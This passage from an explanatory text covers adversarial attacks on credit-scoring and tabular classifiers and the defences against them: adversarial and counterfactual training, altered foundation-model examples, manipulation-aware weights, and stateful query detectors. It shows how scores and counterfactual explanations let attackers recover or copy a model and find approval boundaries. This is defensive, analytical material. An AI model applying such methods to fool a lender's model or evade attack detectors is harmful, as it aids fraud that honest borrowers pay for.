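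Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because good and bad borrowers overlap near the boundary. To make every current denial withstand changes of 0.1 to both features, the bank can raise its approval threshold from 0 to 0.7. If income and debt are independent and follow bell curves, the higher threshold would reject about 13% of the applicants the bank now approves, whether or not they lied. Bunzel found that defended image networks were about 8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design. Networks trained to make certificates easier to prove can lose much more accuracy.

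Training against an attack with ten gradient steps takes about eleven times as long as ordinary training, because each step adds another pass through the network to every training pass. Training against a one-step attack takes only twice as long, but the network may learn to mask its gradients at that one step and remain easy to fool with a longer search.

The formula also keeps the correct class y fixed, which treats every change as gaming rather than improvement. That is right for forged figures, but a bank that uses this formula also trains its model to ignore small, genuine rises in income.

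Results on tabular data vary a lot between models. Djilani and colleagues tested their attacks on both ordinary credit models and adversarially trained versions. The table shows the percentage of rejected loans each model classified correctly.

| Model | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 5.6 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
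| RLN | 0.0 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| STG | 52.6 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| VIME | 2.8 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
| TabNet | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training made TabTransformer and RLN far more robust. But it ruined STG, which had been the most robust of these models, and TabNet, which then approved every loan it should have rejected.

These percentages cover only the class under attack, so a model that rejected everybody would score 100%. On the intensive-care data, adversarial training raised the share of deaths that TabNet predicted correctly before any attack from 79.7% to 98.4%. The model may simply predict death more often, including for patients who survive. After retraining, a tester should measure accuracy on both classes before measuring robustness.

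### Feeding counterfactuals back into training

A counterfactual search built for testing can also produce training data. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) run a search during training and use its results to train the model.

Suppose the search starts from the applicant at (0, 0) and moves toward the boundary at (0.12, −0.16). On the way it passes (0.06, −0.08), where the model still denies the application. This unfinished counterfactual is only a small change to the original, so the trainer labels it "deny" and trains the model on it, as in adversarial training. The search passes through such points anyway, so finding them takes almost no extra computation.

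Once the search crosses the boundary, the trainer compares the finished counterfactual with a real borrower who repaid. Training then raises the model's "approve" score for the real borrower and lowers it for the counterfactual. If the model gives high scores to applications that look nothing like those of good borrowers, this gradually corrects it. The full objective is

classification loss + a · (counterfactual's score − real row's score) + b · (loss on unfinished counterfactuals) + c · (penalty on large scores)

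where a, b and c set the balance. The last term stops the scores from growing without limit.

Altmeyer and colleagues tested small neural networks on nine datasets: four artificial ones, four tables (census records, Californian house prices and two sets of credit data) and one set of handwritten digits. They attacked the networks with one-step and 40-step gradient methods that could change each feature by up to 0.1.

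On the real data, the accuracy of conventionally trained networks sometimes fell almost to zero under attack, while networks with counterfactual training lost much less accuracy. Altmeyer and colleagues plot these gains as curves, without exact figures. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same except on one of the credit datasets, Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially. On the artificial data, the attacks hardly affected either kind of network.

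A conventionally trained network is a weak baseline, since most forms of adversarial training would probably beat it too. Altmeyer and colleagues also tested a version of their method that used only the unfinished counterfactuals, and the full method was more robust. But they didn't compare it with the best robust networks, and they say robustness was a by-product of their main goal, better explanations.

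The tests also do not rule out gradient masking. On the census data, the counterfactual search reached its target class for 99% of inputs on the conventional network but only 68% after counterfactual training. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the method removes implausible solutions, so the search needs more steps. That may be right, but gradient masking could also make a gradient search fail more often after retraining, and they ran no attack that works without gradients.

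Their method can also make a model less sensitive to features that people can't change, such as age. When the trainer compares an applicant with a real borrower, it sets the borrower's age to the applicant's, so the comparison doesn't train the model to rely on age. This made counterfactuals that leave these protected features unchanged about 18% closer on average across the nine datasets, and 66% closer on Give Me Some Credit.

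This helps an honest applicant, who can change the decision with less effort, but it may also help a liar, who has less to misstate. A bank could instead try protecting the features that are easiest to fake, but Altmeyer and colleagues didn't test this.

Counterfactual training takes longer than ordinary training and depends heavily on its settings. Using it for only the second half of training also worked, so a bank might be able to improve an existing model without starting again.

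### Changing a foundation model's examples

Tabular foundation models allow another defence, because they classify each new row with the help of labelled example rows. Djilani and colleagues left the model's parameters alone and replaced some of these examples with attacked versions:

1. Split the example rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as the model's examples.
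3. Put the altered rows back with their correct labels, and move on to the next part.
4. Repeat for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the original rows so that no change exceeds the limit of 0.3.

The new examples show the model what an attacked row looks like and which class it belongs to. Djilani and colleagues compared this with adversarial training of the model's parameters. The table gives the percentage of the attacked class that each model classified correctly under the full Constrained Adaptive Attack, with a limit of 0.5. They used the same attack to build both defences.

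| Model | Defence | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | none | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabPFNv2 | new parameters | 12.0 | 31.2 | 31.1 |
| TabPFNv2 | new examples | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL | none | 10.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 |
| TabICL | new parameters | 20.4 | 22.6 | 32.2 |
| TabICL | new examples | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

Changing the examples helped much more than changing the parameters, and the two took about the same computing time. Accuracy on unaltered rows fell by at most about two percentage points.

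How well the defence works depends on the attack used to produce the new examples. When Djilani and colleagues built it with only the fast gradient half of their attack, TabPFNv2 classified 94.7% of phishing addresses correctly under that half but only 25.9% under the full attack, hardly better than with no defence. The higher figures in the table may also be too optimistic, because another attack, or more rounds of the same one, could cause more errors.

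A bank that already uses a foundation model has good reason to try new examples. If a bank can choose its model, it could do better with a conventional network, since the adversarially trained TabTransformer kept 69.9% on the credit data. The bank would have to check that adversarial training hadn't ruined the network, as it did STG and TabNet.

### Choosing features that are costly to fake

A bank can also make deception more expensive by changing how much each feature counts. At the prices used earlier, raising the score by one point costs €200 through income and €250 through debt. If the bank lowers the weight on income from 3 to 2, a point through income costs €300. The applicant at (0, 0) would then hide debt instead, and the cheapest deception would rise from €200 to €250. Lowering the weight on income further would not raise that minimum, because hiding debt would still cost €250.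 The drawback is that the model makes less use of income, which predicts repayment.

To choose the weights well, the bank needs to know how hard each change is for people to make. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured this in a large field experiment in Kenya. Participants installed a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones and paid them based on that use, much as some lenders use phone records to decide who gets credit.

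The researchers first offered people payments for changing particular kinds of phone use, and used the responses to estimate how costly each kind was to change. They used these costs to build decision rules that accounted for manipulation in advance, then paid people according to either these rules or conventional ones. Some participants learned how the rule worked, so they knew which behaviour would earn them more.

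*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the rules that anticipated manipulation outperformed the conventional ones. The method is meant to keep working even when everyone knows the rule, whereas disclosing a rule normally makes gaming worse.

A small example shows why anticipating manipulation can work better than either trusting a feature or dropping it. Suppose a borrower's ability to repay is the sum of their savings and their number of phone calls, both standardised and independent of each other. Nobody can fake savings, but half of borrowers respond to a weight of β on calls by making 2β extra calls each. The other half make none.

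The manipulation raises half the predictions by β × 2β = 2β². The lender can subtract the average rise, β², which leaves every prediction too high or too low by β². Together with the error from giving calls too little weight, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

| Weight on calls | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 (ignores manipulation when setting the weight) | 1.00 |
| 0 (drops the feature) | 1.00 |
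| 0.59 (anticipates manipulation) | 0.29 |

Designing a rule to account for manipulation makes it less accurate if no manipulation happens. If nobody made extra calls, the third rule would still have an error of 0.29, while the first, without its correction for the average rise, would have none. Manipulation does damage in this example because borrowers add different numbers of calls. If everyone added the same number, the lender could subtract the rise exactly and give calls their full weight.

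The Kenyan experiment is stronger evidence than a laboratory attack because real people decided whether changing their behaviour was worth the money. But they had to use their phones differently, while a loan applicant can type a false number. The cost of changing phone use is also a poor guide to the price of a forged payslip or to what someone would do for a €10,000 loan. A bank would have to measure what manipulation costs its own applicants, and measure it again as prices change.

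### Revealing less to attackers

A bank that displays scores can round them or show only the decision. If the loan model rounded its score to the nearest whole number, the three queries that revealed its weights, at (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), would all return −1. But a tester could take a bigger step, to (10, 0), which returns 29. That is 30 more than the score at (0, 0), and dividing by 10 gives the exact weight of 3. A range check on income would block that input, but smaller steps would still give a rough estimate.

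Showing only the decision removes this shortcut but still allows label-only attacks. The search that followed the boundary took 55 queries to get within 2% of the minimal distance. With a limit of ten queries, the attacker could still bisect along the income axis and find an approval at 0.333. The applicant would then have to overstate income by about €4,667, which is more conspicuous than the smallest possible change to both features but would still get the application approved.

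Query limits also affect honest people who want to know what they could borrow, and an attacker can evade the limits by opening several accounts. Some operators therefore look for suspicious query patterns across all accounts.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a detector for image classifiers that first looks for groups of similar images. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, with some randomness so that an attacker can't predict the result, and compares random pieces of each image with pieces of earlier ones. It then checks whether the classifier's probabilities for a group follow a pattern over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the previous answer, so the probabilities tend to be correlated from one query to the next. Frames from a security camera can look just as similar without showing this pattern.

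Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 7,000 ordinary images, 2,000 of them camera stills. They tested five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, and compared their detector with Blacklight, an older detector that uses only similarity. The table shows averages over the five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 detection | CIFAR-10 false alarms | ImageNet detection | ImageNet false alarms |
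|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The new detector's highest false-alarm rate was 9%, on ImageNet with the Boundary Attack. In a separate test, it raised no alarm on any of 100 sequences of successive camera images.

The 6% is hard to interpret. For this test, Lee and colleagues define false alarms as a share of the flagged queries, so a detector that catches all 50 attack queries would also flag about three innocent ones. Elsewhere they describe false alarms as innocent queries wrongly flagged, which could mean a share of all innocent queries. Six percent of 7,000 is 420, so almost nine out of ten alarms would be false. An operator who plans to ban accounts needs to know which figure is right.

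Detection may also come too late. The detector needed an average of about 20 queries to detect an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack, which Lee and colleagues didn't test, fooled an ImageNet network on 55% of images within 50 queries. An attack prepared on a surrogate may need only one query, so the detector would have no series of similar inputs to find.

The detector takes about five milliseconds per ImageNet query on an ordinary processor. It would probably work less well for loans, because an applicant who tries slightly higher incomes to see how much they need to earn produces the same pattern of queries as an attacker. Adaptive attackers have also weakened earlier detectors, so this one may fail against new attacks even if it does well against known ones.

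### What explanations give away

A bank that hides its scores and limits queries may still reveal part of its decision boundary if it tells every rejected applicant what salary and debt would have led to approval. Applicants can work toward those figures, but they can also falsely report them on their next application.

Such explanations can also help someone copy the whole model. Suppose the bank tells the applicant at (0, 0) that the nearest approval is at (0.12, −0.16). If the boundary is straight, it passes through that point at right angles to the path from (0, 0):

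0.12(u − 0.12) − 0.16(v + 0.16) = 0

Multiplying out and dividing by 0.04 gives 3u − 4v = 1, which is the bank's exact boundary. Finding it took one letter, compared with about 20 label-only queries before. If the bank changes just one feature per explanation, two letters are enough, since the points (1/3, 0) and (0, −1/4) determine the same line.

A neural network's boundary isn't straight, so copying it takes more explanations than copying a straight one. In 2020 Ulrich Aïvodji, Alexandre Bolot and Sébastien Gambs trained copies of models on the counterfactuals the originals returned. They reported that the copies agreed closely with the originals even when trained with few queries. An attacker with a good copy can run millions of queries on it in private, where no query limit or detector applies.

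European law nevertheless gives people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile-phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a person in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

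A company can't withhold information about its model simply by calling the model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose.

The bank's best argument for secrecy is that a fraud ring can collect hundreds of explanations from individual applicants, use them to build a copy of its classifier, and sell false applications designed to pass. Honest borrowers then pay for the losses through higher interest rates. Disclosure may also force the bank to drop useful features that are easy to fake, which would make its decisions less accurate for everyone.

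The applicant can reply that secrecy mostly hurts honest people. Someone who doesn't know why the bank refused them can't correct an error in their records or show that the decision depended on something unlawful. A fraudster can find the boundary without any explanation, using a few dozen labels or another bank's records. If two false numbers are enough to get a loan, the bank's main problem is that it doesn't verify the numbers applicants give.

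The applicant's case for getting an explanation seems much stronger with a decision about a real person than with an online tool that gives counterfactuals for any data a visitor types in, because nobody needs hundreds of explanations about invented applicants to contest a decision. A bank could therefore explain each actual decision to the person it concerns, prefer features it verifies, and refuse to produce explanations in bulk.

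The bank could also avoid giving the exact boundary. If the nearest approval requires €4,667 more income, the bank could truthfully say that €6,000 more would have been enough. The larger figure may also be better advice. Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, found that ordinary mishaps, such as a return on savings that falls short, often make a minimal counterfactual fail. However, some applicants will work for an extra €1,333 that they didn't need for approval.
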